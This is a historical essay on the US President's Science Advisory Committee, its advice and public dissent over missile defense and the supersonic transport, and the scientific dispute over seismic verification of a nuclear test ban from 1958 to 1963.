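Three years after the AEC revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, President Eisenhower gave scientists better access to the White House than they had even during World War II. He was responding to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on October 4, 1957.

Truman had already set up a committee of science advisers in 1951, inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, which managed production for the Korean War, but he never asked its advice. According to Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, the members nearly resigned together. Eisenhower met with them in March 1954, and James Killian, the president of MIT, then led a 42-man study of surprise attack. Garwin (2012), in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, credits the study's intelligence panel with originating the U-2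 spy plane and the first photographic satellites.

Eleven days after the launch, Eisenhower asked the committee whether the Soviets were outpacing American science. I. I. Rabi, its chairman, had befriended Eisenhower when Eisenhower was president of Columbia University. Rabi answered that the Soviets could soon pass the United States and said the president needed a science adviser. Killian suggested a committee to support the adviser, and Eisenhower agreed to both. He appointed Killian in early November and moved an enlarged committee into the White House on November 21, according to the Eisenhower Library's *White House Office, Office of the Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1977).

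Eisenhower also needed science advisers who did not work for the armed services to check the services' claims. The services were competing for missile programs and leaking exaggerated accounts of Soviet strength.

### How the committee worked

PSAC nominated its own chairman, who was always the president's science adviser. Its part-time members did much of their work through panels. About a dozen were active at any time, each with 10 to 15 members, one or two of whom usually sat on PSAC. All PSAC members had high-level clearances, but some panels on space and intelligence required special clearances. A dozen or so full-time scientists served both the adviser and the committee, and in 1962 this staff became the Office of Science and Technology (OST).

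The science adviser and PSAC existed to give the president and his budget office a check on what *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* calls the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of the agencies. For example, the Army had a missile-defense system ready to deploy every year, with excellent contractors behind it. Before each year's budget decisions, the Strategic Military Panel, on which Garwin sat for as long as PSAC existed, sent the president a Top Secret assessment of how well the system would perform and how an attacker could defeat it.

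Garwin recalls that PSAC did little to promote government spending on science, because that would have been a conflict of interest. The record is more mixed, since four of the six important reports Rigden lists from Eisenhower's second term concern research, universities, particle accelerators or science education.

Even White House officials could overlook PSAC. In 1969 its Vietnam panel interviewed Chester Cooper, who had worked on the war for the president's national security adviser. Cooper had not known that PSAC existed, although three of its panels had been deeply involved in the war while he was working on it.

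### Six advisers and their access

| Adviser | Years | President | Came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Killian | 1957–1959 | Eisenhower | MIT (president) |
| George Kistiakowsky | 1959–1961 | Eisenhower | Harvard (chemistry) |
| Jerome Wiesner | 1961–1963 | Kennedy | MIT (electrical engineering) |
| Donald Hornig | 1964–1969 | Johnson | Princeton (chemistry) |
| Lee DuBridge | 1969–1970 | Nixon | Caltech (president) |
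| Edward David | 1970–1973 | Nixon | Bell Laboratories |

Science advisers often say that their influence depends on a personal relationship with the president, as several told Physics Today. *Presidential Science Advice* (Simmons 1975), a memo for President Ford's White House and the most detailed comparison of these six men, supports that only in part. It places the peak of influence under Eisenhower, although neither Killian nor Kistiakowsky was personally close to him. Both had his respect, could see him easily, and routinely attended the National Security Council, where he discussed defense policy. They also shared many of his goals, including a nuclear test ban.

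Wiesner was the only science adviser with a close, informal friendship with his president. He boasted that PSAC's panels let him judge weapons projects better than the secretary of defense could. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, built up a larger staff, and Wiesner's direct access to Kennedy on defense shrank. Wiesner also had limited influence on space policy, despite the friendship. Hornig, then a PSAC member, recalled that the committee advised against a Moon landing because of the cost, and Kennedy went ahead. Wiesner then lost a fight with NASA over the route. He wanted to assemble a large spacecraft in Earth orbit and fly it directly to the Moon, while NASA preferred to send a small lander down from lunar orbit, the method used in the 1969 landing.

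Hornig had almost no access to President Johnson. His memos were so long and technical that Johnson's staff had to attach short notes explaining them. Johnson also suspected him of lobbying for scientists and of helping "draft dodgers" hide in graduate schools. In those years PSAC produced some of its best studies, on the environment, the oceans and the world food supply, but they had little effect on policy.

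Hornig's poor access only partly explains this failure. Eugene Skolnikoff, who had worked for the science adviser, and Harvey Brooks, a PSAC member for ten years, also blamed the reports. They wrote in *Science* in 1975 that PSAC or OST had foreseen almost every crisis of the 1970s but had not worked out what each would mean for a politician. The energy report, for instance, did not explain how a shortage might affect the economy or foreign policy. Killian gave another reason in a letter to Vice President Rockefeller. He wrote that the White House had no domestic policy staff to take up such studies, as the National Security Council staff did for defense studies.

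DuBridge was fairly close to Nixon, but he relied on the friendship to get around the budget office and other White House staff, and this approach soon failed. PSAC could still affect a decision under Nixon when his staff wanted an answer. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked it for a study of chemical and biological warfare. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and after the panel asked how he meant to treat toxins, he renounced those too. Garwin says the panel's technical work was only a small part of the reason for the original decision, so the extension to toxins is better evidence of the panel's influence.

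### Private advice against missile defense

Missile defense is a better test of the common view, because the scientists' advice changed little in ten years while presidents' decisions changed a lot. In November 1957 the Army proposed to turn its antiaircraft missiles into an ABM system within three years, for $6.7 billion. The Air Force questioned whether it would work and soon announced its own system. Eisenhower consulted PSAC and decided against deploying an ABM system. Kennedy attacked him for this in the 1960 campaign, but after taking office he received the same advice and also decided against deployment. PSAC probably influenced both decisions, although the price and the quarrel between the services also gave the presidents reason to wait.

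By 1967 Johnson was under much stronger pressure to deploy an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. The Soviet Union was building a defense around Moscow, China had the bomb, and the Senate had voted $167.9 million in ABM funding that the administration had not requested. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed deployment. He brought in the men who had served as presidential science adviser or as director of defense research and engineering to meet Johnson. All of them advised against deployment except John Foster, the director at the time, but Johnson was not persuaded.

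On September 14 Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make the lack of a missile defense a campaign issue. Four days later McNamara announced Sentinel, a light system meant to stop a Chinese attack. Time's *THE ABM* repeated a joke that Sentinel was a defense against Republicans. The scientific case against missile defense was no weaker than it had been under Eisenhower, and the advisers had access to the president, but refusing to deploy a system had become politically riskier for him.

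In his speech McNamara named seven of the scientists and said they had unanimously opposed a defense against Soviet attack. He did not mention that all but Foster had also opposed the system he was announcing. He was using the authority of men whose advice the administration had just rejected, which is one of the clearer signs of co-optation.

### The public fight over ABM

Garwin and Bethe's *Scientific American* article of March 1968 made public the technical case that PSAC had been making in secret. Much of it rests on simple physics. Above the atmosphere, no air slows light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead and radar has trouble telling them apart. Clouds of fine wire can hide the warhead, and a nuclear explosion at high altitude can leave a patch of electrically charged air that blocks radar. A defender can wait for the atmosphere to slow the decoys, but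 then has well under a minute to intercept the warhead and can protect only a small area. An attacker can also send more warheads than the defender has interceptors.

In March 1969, after protests in the suburbs, Nixon moved the planned sites away from cities and renamed the system Safeguard. Its main job was now to protect the silos of American Minuteman missiles. This was technically easier than defending cities, because silos are small and hardened, and the defense can succeed even if some are lost. Bethe accepted part of the case. According to Time, he told senators that the components were "well designed" and that short-range interceptors should protect Minuteman sites. So the dispute was partly about whether Safeguard, which used equipment designed for Sentinel, was a sensible way to protect silos.

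The Senate Armed Services Committee heard no opposing witnesses in 1968. A Foreign Relations subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore heard opponents the following spring, including Killian, Kistiakowsky, York and Bethe. When asked for independent scientists who supported Safeguard, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supplied eight names, and Gore invited four. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences until 1962, declined, saying his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". Teller and the physicist Eugene Wigner supported Safeguard as a first step toward a national defense, though Nixon had said he was not building one. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald would accept a very limited deployment if the government also developed a better system.

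Laird's deputy, David Packard, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outsider he had talked to during the review. Panofsky testified two days later that they had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought deployment unwise. Packard later conceded in writing that the Pentagon had consulted PSAC three days after Nixon announced his decision.

In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, so construction could begin at the first two sites.

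The administration asked for more Safeguard sites in 1970, and Senator William Fulbright told Foster that every former presidential science adviser opposed the expansion. Foster replied that he had assembled a committee with more opponents of Safeguard than supporters and told its members to put politics aside. He said the committee had reported that "this equipment will do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do". Lawrence O'Neill, whose research institute worked on ABM under contract, chaired the committee. Two of its members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, who had led PSAC's panel on strategic weapons, wrote to Gore to object. Drell said Foster had implied that "we made recommendations that in fact we did not make". Goldberger told the subcommittee that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any angle.

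The Pentagon released the O'Neill report that July. The committee had concluded that Minuteman could be defended more cost-effectively, and had not agreed on whether Safeguard could stop a Chinese attack. Foster had offered his statement as an answer to senators who said that scientists opposed deployment, and for that purpose it was misleading. It might be defensible if he meant only that the equipment would function.

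Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It had these main terms:

- Neither country could build a defense of its whole territory.
- Each could defend two areas, its capital and one missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
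- Each would check compliance with its own satellites and other technical means, and neither would interfere with the other's.
- The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice. The United States did so in 2002.

The treaty's ban on national defenses matches what PSAC's panels had argued for years, but the scientists' influence on it is harder to judge. Both governments wanted to save money and limit the other's weapons, and scientists from the two countries had also discussed the subject privately. Nixon's officials argued that Moscow would negotiate seriously only if the United States was building something it could trade away. If they were right, the critics' defeat in the 1969 vote helped produce the treaty. The critics have a stronger claim to credit for the closeness of that vote, in which half the Senate opposed a weapons program that Congress would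 normally have approved.

### The supersonic transport

The fight over the supersonic transport (SST), a passenger aircraft meant to fly faster than sound, took place during the ABM debate and involved some of the same people. In 1963 Kennedy had committed the government to helping develop the SST, partly because Britain and France were building the Concorde. By 1969 its planned weight had grown from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and the expected sonic boom had grown with it. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration had subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, all weaker than those expected from the SST. More than 15,000 people complained, and 27 percent of the residents polled did not feel they could learn to live with the booms.

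*The Supersonic Transport* (2019) recounts that Nixon ordered two reviews of the project when he took office. A committee of officials, including DuBridge, carried out one, and its working panels returned highly unfavorable reports. Outside experts under Garwin carried out the other and recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. In September 1969 Nixon went ahead with the project anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

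DuBridge then changed his public position. In March 1969 he had written that the plane had "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later he wrote that he now shared the president's faith that industry would solve the plane's problems, and told one member of Congress, "I am a soldier." This resembles co-optation more than anything else in PSAC's history, since Nixon gained the use of DuBridge's good name without changing the project in return. DuBridge may have acted out of ordinary loyalty, which most presidents expect of their staff.

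Representative Henry Reuss got the officials' documents released in the fall of 1969, but the White House kept the Garwin report secret. DuBridge wrote to Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". The American Civil Liberties Union sued for its release under the Freedom of Information Act, on behalf of officials of Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club. In April 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that OST was an agency subject to the act, and the White House released the report that August. The lawsuit set a useful precedent, but it came too late for the debate because Congress had ended the project in March.

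DuBridge's public mention of the report had meanwhile led several congressional committees to invite Garwin to testify in 1970. His second term on PSAC ran from 1969 to 1972, according to the American Institute of Physics history page *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*. Garwin testified that the government had loosened the contract each time Boeing missed a requirement, and that one SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets. He was comparing 125 decibels for the SST with a 108-decibel limit for ordinary jets, and the 17-decibel difference is a factor of about 50 in sound power.

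The Senate voted 52 to 41 against further money for the supersonic transport in December 1970. David, who had replaced DuBridge that September, protested the vote in a statement with 34 prominent scientists and engineers. Garwin deserves some of the credit for the vote, but many others had worked against the plane. William Shurcliff, a physicist who used only public information and ran a citizens' league in his spare time, had campaigned against it since 1967. Russell Train, the president's own environmental adviser, warned Congress about damage to the upper atmosphere, and fifteen well-known economists opposed the subsidy. Reuss's documents alone had changed almost no votes in 1969, but they mattered more once the environment had become an election issue and senators had to explain their votes at home.

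### Whether an adviser may dissent in public

In the cases Primack and von Hippel studied in *Advice and Dissent* (1974), scientists' public activities and publicly available information affected outcomes much more than confidential advice did. Their sample favors that result because they chose issues that had already become national controversies. When a president quietly took his advisers' advice, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did on ABM, there was usually no controversy to study.

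Skolnikoff and Brooks defended secrecy on practical grounds. If a president's options become known too early, lobbies can organize to block the ones they dislike. If publicity embarrasses him over an option he later rejects, he will stop consulting advisers until he has nearly made up his mind. They would have allowed more openness in reviewing the government's research programs, but not in personal advice to the president.

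Other defenders of silence argue that the president alone answers to the voters, so an adviser's duty ends once the president is well informed. *The Advisor's Dilemma* calls this a theory of elected dictatorship. It replies that an adviser is still a citizen, and that knowing more about a danger increases the responsibility to speak. It proposes that advisers disclose policies that may threaten public health and welfare, and speak out when officials suppress or misrepresent information needed for public debate. The Operations Research Society of America took nearly the opposite position in 1971, telling members to report a study only to its sponsor unless they had permission to do otherwise. It published these guidelines with an attack on the testimony of several scientists who had opposed Safeguard. Primack and von Hippel thought the attack unfair because it condemned the critics broadly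 over one narrow technical issue. Still, the attack shows that scientists who dissented publicly could lose credibility with colleagues as well as officials.

The ABM witnesses may have had permission to testify. Garwin recalls that when PSAC members asked DuBridge whether they had to resign first, he consulted Nixon and told them to stay, because Congress ought to have their personal views. If Garwin is right, they met even Beckler's condition that an adviser get consent before going public. But the administration also asked PSAC's members, who almost unanimously opposed Safeguard, to keep those views confidential. The two accounts are compatible only if members could speak for themselves without revealing what the committee had told the president.

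Most advisers were more cautious than either side's rules required. Apart from Garwin and Bethe, the advisers in Primack and von Hippel's cases publicly contradicted officials only after those officials had misrepresented them by name, as happened to Panofsky, Drell and Goldberger.

### The abolition of PSAC

After his re-election in November 1972, Nixon decided to dismantle the whole advisory system. In early 1973 he abolished PSAC, OST and the adviser's post, and gave some of the adviser's duties to the director of the National Science Foundation.

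Many scientists saw this as punishment. *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by the former PSAC member Lewis Branscomb, links the decision to scientists who spoke out against the SST and ABM. Garwin thinks that the conflict over missile defense probably contributed, and that White House staff resented the testimony on both subjects. Rigden calls the two disputes the breaking point, but he mistakenly writes that PSAC's chairman publicly denounced the SST. The critic was Garwin, and the chairmen, DuBridge and David, both defended the SST in public.

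The timing makes it less likely that Nixon abolished PSAC as punishment over the SST. He left the committee in place for almost two years after losing the SST fight, and Garwin served out his term. Nixon also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and an emergency-planning office in the same reorganization, which suggests that he wanted to cut White House agencies more broadly.

Simmons also describes a slow decline that began under Kennedy. The first members had worked together on radar or the atomic bomb and agreed about what mattered. As PSAC took on food, pesticides and energy, it recruited people from many fields who hardly knew one another, and its work seemed less urgent to presidents. The growing national security and budget staffs took over some of its functions. In 1971 OST tried to regain favor by looking for technologies with quick benefits for the public, but the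 effort mostly produced requests for more money. Simmons thought the greatest difficulty in the later years was the scientists' politics. The Vietnam War had politicized them, and they spoke out on the ABM and the SST in ways sure to infuriate a president. Johnson and Nixon both identified their science advisers with scientists in general, and therefore came to see the advisory system itself as a problem.

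Skolnikoff and Brooks add that OST had damaged its own credibility by promoting some research programs while claiming to judge all of them impartially.

These explanations can all be partly true. Public dissent gave Nixon a reason to get rid of his science advisers, and he had little to lose by doing so because they had become less useful to him. But they might have been removed even if they had never dissented in public. Kissinger wrote on a memo from an aide, "We must get PSAC out of strategy," and according to Garwin, he was reacting to PSAC's classified reports.

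Ford restored a science office in the White House in 1976, but he did not bring back PSAC.

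## The scientific dispute over a nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963

While PSAC was advising Eisenhower against missile defense, several of its members were urging him to end nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a test ban in 1958. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The leaders of all three countries apparently wanted a complete ban. They failed to get one partly because scientists disagreed about whether seismic instruments could distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

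### The fallout debate

People first objected to nuclear tests because of fallout, the radioactive debris that explosions in the open air scatter. In 1954, fallout from the American Bravo test, an explosion equal to 15 million tons of TNT, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Physicians and biologists warned that continued testing would cause genetic damage around the world. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published a report on fallout in February 1955 that many critics attacked as a biased defense of testing.

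Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if nuclear tests continued. Edward Teller replied that cigarettes would shorten lives far more than fallout. Both could be right, since a tiny risk to each person can add up to many deaths across the world's population. They were partly arguing about whether better weapons were worth those deaths. Teller and Ernest Lawrence also tried to separate fallout from testing by speaking of a "95% clean" hydrogen bomb. To come near that figure, the bomb had to be very powerful compared with its fission trigger, and to keep fallout low, it had to explode very high in the air.

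Pauling took his petition against testing to the United Nations in January 1958. When the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee subpoenaed him in 1960, he refused to name the people who had helped collect the signatures, because he feared reprisals against them. Andrei Sakharov, who worked in the Soviet weapons program, raised similar objections to fallout.

Fallout also troubled the people who ran the tests. Gerald Johnson, who directed testing for the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. On September 19, 1957, his program set off Rainier, the first nuclear explosion whose radioactive products all stayed underground. It released as much energy as 1,700 tons of TNT. Underground testing could avoid fallout, but it made a complete ban much harder to police.

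### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

A deeply buried explosion sends no debris or flash into the air, so distant observers have to rely on seismic waves. The fastest is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through rock much as sound travels through air. In 1958 the only way experts accepted of using the P-wave to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to check whether it first moved the ground up or down. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down.

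A clear downward first motion at even one station suggested an earthquake. But if the waves were weak, background noise could hide the first motion. The event would then remain unidentified, and someone might have to visit the site.

Rainier was the only underground nuclear test that could show how well seismic detection worked, and Americans were soon arguing about its data. The AEC announced that no station more than 250 miles away had detected the explosion. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 2,300 miles (3,700 kilometers) because of a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales examined that record and found many other signals of similar size within the same 24 hours. Station operators who did not know when to expect Rainier could easily have overlooked its signal.

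Early in 1958 James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under Hans Bethe to study whether the United States could monitor a test ban. The panel reported in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions of one or two kilotons. It also concluded that a ban would carry little risk and would preserve the American lead in weapons. A secret appendix by Brown and Bethe, *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, warned that burying a test might be "the most effective method of concealing the existence of tests", so Teller was wrong when he complained that the panel had completely ignored deliberate cheating.

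### The Conference of Experts, 1958

Eisenhower wanted scientists from both sides to study detection before diplomats negotiated a treaty. Khrushchev at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter, but he agreed in May. Soviet officials saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes the three American delegates as an opponent of a ban (Lawrence), a moderate supporter (Robert Bacher) and a neutral chairman (James Fisk). The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which also included a senior diplomat. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

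The experts quickly agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the sea. For underground tests, they had to decide how many monitoring stations, or control posts, the world needed:

- **The Soviet delegation** proposed 100 to 110 posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could handle underground tests.
- **Two American physicists**, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion.
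- **William Penney**, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. Each land post would have about ten seismometers. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, but only a small percentage at one kiloton.

The conference recommended a network based on Penney's plan. Its members estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The conference did not settle how to decide which suspicious sites to inspect. The Western experts wanted inspectors to visit every site, but the Soviet experts wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

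On August 22, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on October 31 and offered to stop American testing for a year from that date. He was also under public pressure to act, but his timing is good evidence that the scientists influenced him, because he had made political talks conditional on their agreement and the Pentagon and the AEC opposed a ban.

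### New test data and the Berkner panel

New test data soon cast doubt on the agreement. In October 1958, just before the halt began, the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series in Nevada. The seismic waves were only about 60 percent as strong as experts had expected from the Rainier data, and the first motion was harder to see. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* includes the seismologists' conclusion that the Geneva claims for five kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT". Fisk explained at the meeting that the new data barely changed the estimates for detecting explosions, but showed that identifying them would be harder than previously thought.

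American diplomats gave the new results to the Soviet delegation on January 5, 1959. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

Killian appointed the physicist Lloyd Berkner to lead a Panel on Seismic Improvement. Its members included Bethe, Romney, the seismologist Frank Press and the statistician John Tukey. They first met in January and recommended considering four improvements:

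- study the slower waves that travel along the earth's surface, which might identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more;
- place small unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake regions;
- install 100 seismometers at each control post instead of ten;
- lower seismometers into deep holes, away from noise at the surface.

In March Berkner's panel reported that the unmanned stations could identify 98 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton. The stations offered a way to repair the Geneva plan, but this would require many more instruments on Soviet territory. The panel also recommended about $18 million a year for seismology, which had been receiving about $0.7 million, and the government provided the money.

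### Decoupling

Early in 1959, test-ban supporters faced a second problem. At Teller's suggestion, Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, had studied how a country could hide an underground test. They proposed setting off the bomb in a very large cavity, a method called decoupling.

A bomb packed tightly into rock melts and crushes the rock around it and pushes it permanently outward, producing strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas has room to expand and presses less hard on the walls. If the pressure stays low enough, the rock flexes and springs back, and the waves are much weaker. Once the cavity is large enough, enlarging it further weakens the waves almost no more. Latter's group calculated that decoupling could make the waves up to 300 times smaller.

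Seismologists' later formulas show what this would mean for a five-kiloton explosion, the size for which the Geneva experts had designed their network. Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which each whole step means a wave ten times larger. For an ordinary buried explosion in the wet volcanic rock of the Nevada Test Site, a formula published in 1981 gives

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 5 is about 0.70, so the magnitude is 3.92 + 0.57, or 4.49. To find the magnitude of the same explosion in a cavity, subtract the logarithm of the decoupling factor. For Latter's factor of 300 that is 2.48, which leaves a magnitude of 2.01.

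The United States tested the idea in 1966 with Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had created. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) puts the measured reduction in the seismic signal at a factor of about 72. That lowers the magnitude by 1.86, the logarithm of 72, so the five-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of 2.63.

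The rock also matters. For the main Soviet test site, in East Kazakhstan, a 1992 formula gives m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y. The same explosion would look about half a magnitude larger there:

| Five-kiloton explosion | Nevada formula | East Kazakhstan formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fully coupled | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| Reduced by a factor of 300 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Reduced by a factor of 72 | 2.63 | 3.12 |

In 1959 Romney thought that the Geneva network would reliably detect events only down to a magnitude of about 4 to 4.5. By that estimate, a decoupled five-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have been completely hidden with either the Sterling factor or Latter's. Richards and Zavales later concluded that the network, which nobody built, would have worked down to about magnitude 3. In that case, the test would have been right at the limit of detection with the Sterling factor and well below it with Latter's.

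The two factors are not quite comparable. Latter (1960) explained in *Concealment of Underground Explosions* that his factor of 300 compared a bomb in a salt cavity with one packed into Nevada rock. In the Cowboy tests, which used chemical explosives in salt, the cavity reduced the waves by a factor of only about 120 compared with explosives packed into the same salt. Latter stood by his 300 and suggested that salt produced weaker waves than Nevada rock. The 1961 Gnome test counted against this explanation, because three kilotons in New Mexico salt produced stronger signals than five kilotons had in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) adds that chemical explosives work less efficiently in a cavity. After correcting for this, seismologists got a factor of about 70 from Cowboy too.

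Latter also claimed that a cheater could explode 20 kilotons in a cavity meant for one or two kilotons without the Geneva network detecting it. The Soviet Union came closest to trying this in 1976, when it set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity too small to decouple it fully. The seismic waves shrank by a factor of only 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded them.

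Such a cavity would be difficult to build in secret. To fully decouple a five-kiloton explosion in salt, a country would need a hollow sphere at least 86 meters across, nearly a kilometer underground. The usual method is to dissolve the salt with water, which could take up to a year and would leave enormous amounts of brine to get rid of.

### Experts divided by nationality

Soviet and Western scientists met again in November and December 1959, as Technical Working Group 2, to discuss the new data. They disagreed about nearly everything. Soviet scientists attacked the American seismograph because it was not exactly the type the experts had specified in 1958. The seismologist Yurii Riznichenko also wanted to exclude readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometers from the explosion, where the structure of the earth weakens seismic waves. Romney and Tukey accused him of discarding valid data.

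These choices led to rival formulas for the magnitude m of an explosion of Y kilotons. The Americans used m = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y and the Soviet scientists used m = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y, so they predicted magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2 for a one-kiloton explosion. This small gap had a large effect because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000. The later Nevada formula gives a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two predictions. At the Soviet test site the figure was 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had predicted.

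Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality. But he found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans had no instructions to emphasize disagreement. The data were uncertain enough for both sides to defend their readings sincerely. The group could not agree on a joint conclusion, so it attached separate statements by the three delegations to its report.

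### Teller and Bethe

The Americans were also divided, but they disagreed less about physics than their public quarrel suggested. At the 1959 meeting Bethe, who wanted a test ban, and Latter, who opposed one, presented the theory of decoupling together. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". The Soviet experts first disputed the theory, then conceded that it was valid but said nobody had shown that decoupling would work in practice.

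Teller argued on technical grounds that a determined cheater would find ways to hide tests faster than inspectors could find ways to detect them. He wrote in 1958 that "the bootlegger has a great advantage" over the police. He also thought the United States needed more tests to improve its weapons and learn about their effects.

His case against a ban also rested on beliefs about politics. In an essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), he argued that democracies would obey a ban while dictatorships tested in secret, so an unenforceable ban would shift power to dictators. He compared the situation to the 1930s, when peaceful nations had disarmed and given Hitler his chance. He also believed that the United States could recover from a nuclear war within a few years if it built enough shelters. Someone with these views could see falling behind the Soviet Union as a greater danger than an unlimited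 arms race.

Bethe agreed that a country could hide some explosions but doubted it would gain much. His 1958 panel thought that the United States was ahead and that further testing by both sides would erode its lead. In a speech in January 1962, he said that people had grossly exaggerated the value of tests and that there was "very little to learn", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Value Of A-Tests Much Exaggerated*. He also said the cavity theory implied that Americans thought the Russians capable of cheating on a massive scale. He seems to have found this unlikely, though he did not claim that physics could rule it out.

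They also applied different standards of proof. As the Office of Technology Assessment explains, a slight chance of getting caught may deter a cheater, but a worried rival usually wants much more certainty that cheating would be detected.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a large series of explosions. Bethe led a panel that studied them and concluded that Soviet scientists had made sizable gains and had done much of the preparation during the testing pause. This supported Teller's warning against relying on Soviet restraint without a treaty. It was weaker evidence that the Soviet Union would secretly break a treaty, because it had resumed testing openly.

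### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

From 1960 on, the diplomats bargained over how many inspections and stations to allow. That February the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and asked for about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the threshold in March but rejected the inspection quota and also wanted a pause in smaller tests.

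Research narrowed the gap between the American and Soviet positions on inspections. American seismologists found that they had relied on poor earthquake records from the 1930s, and they reduced their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private international meetings on arms control, suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". The Soviet government adopted the idea and offered to host three. By early 1963 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year, and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

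The United States soon lowered its demand to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would not go above three. Soviet officials feared that inspectors would spy, and Kennedy probably could not have won two-thirds of the Senate for a complete ban even with more inspections. Public alarm over fallout had grown again after heavy testing in 1961 and 1962, when scientists warned of radioactive iodine in milk.

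On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev accepted a treaty that would not ban underground tests. Negotiations began in Moscow on July 15. The Americans tried once more for a complete ban and asked for Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, to meet his Soviet counterparts. Soviet officials said that these counterparts were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. After a few days the negotiators turned to the partial ban, and they finished the text on July 25.

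The Limited Test Ban Treaty allowed underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the country that conducted them. It created no inspections or control posts, because each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside the other's territory. In December 1958, the AEC had suggested starting with a ban on atmospheric tests. PSAC warned at the time that such a ban would address concern about fallout but would probably "in the long run, have little effect on weapon development".

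Scientists testified on both sides when the Senate considered the treaty in August. Teller told senators that if they approved it, they would have "given away the future safety of this country". John Foster, then director of Livermore, called the treaty disadvantageous on technical and military grounds. Norris Bradbury, who directed Los Alamos, supported it on condition that the government keep up a vigorous program of underground tests. Bethe regretted the lack of a complete ban but welcomed the treaty as a first step. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, credits Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, with a key role in winning approval.

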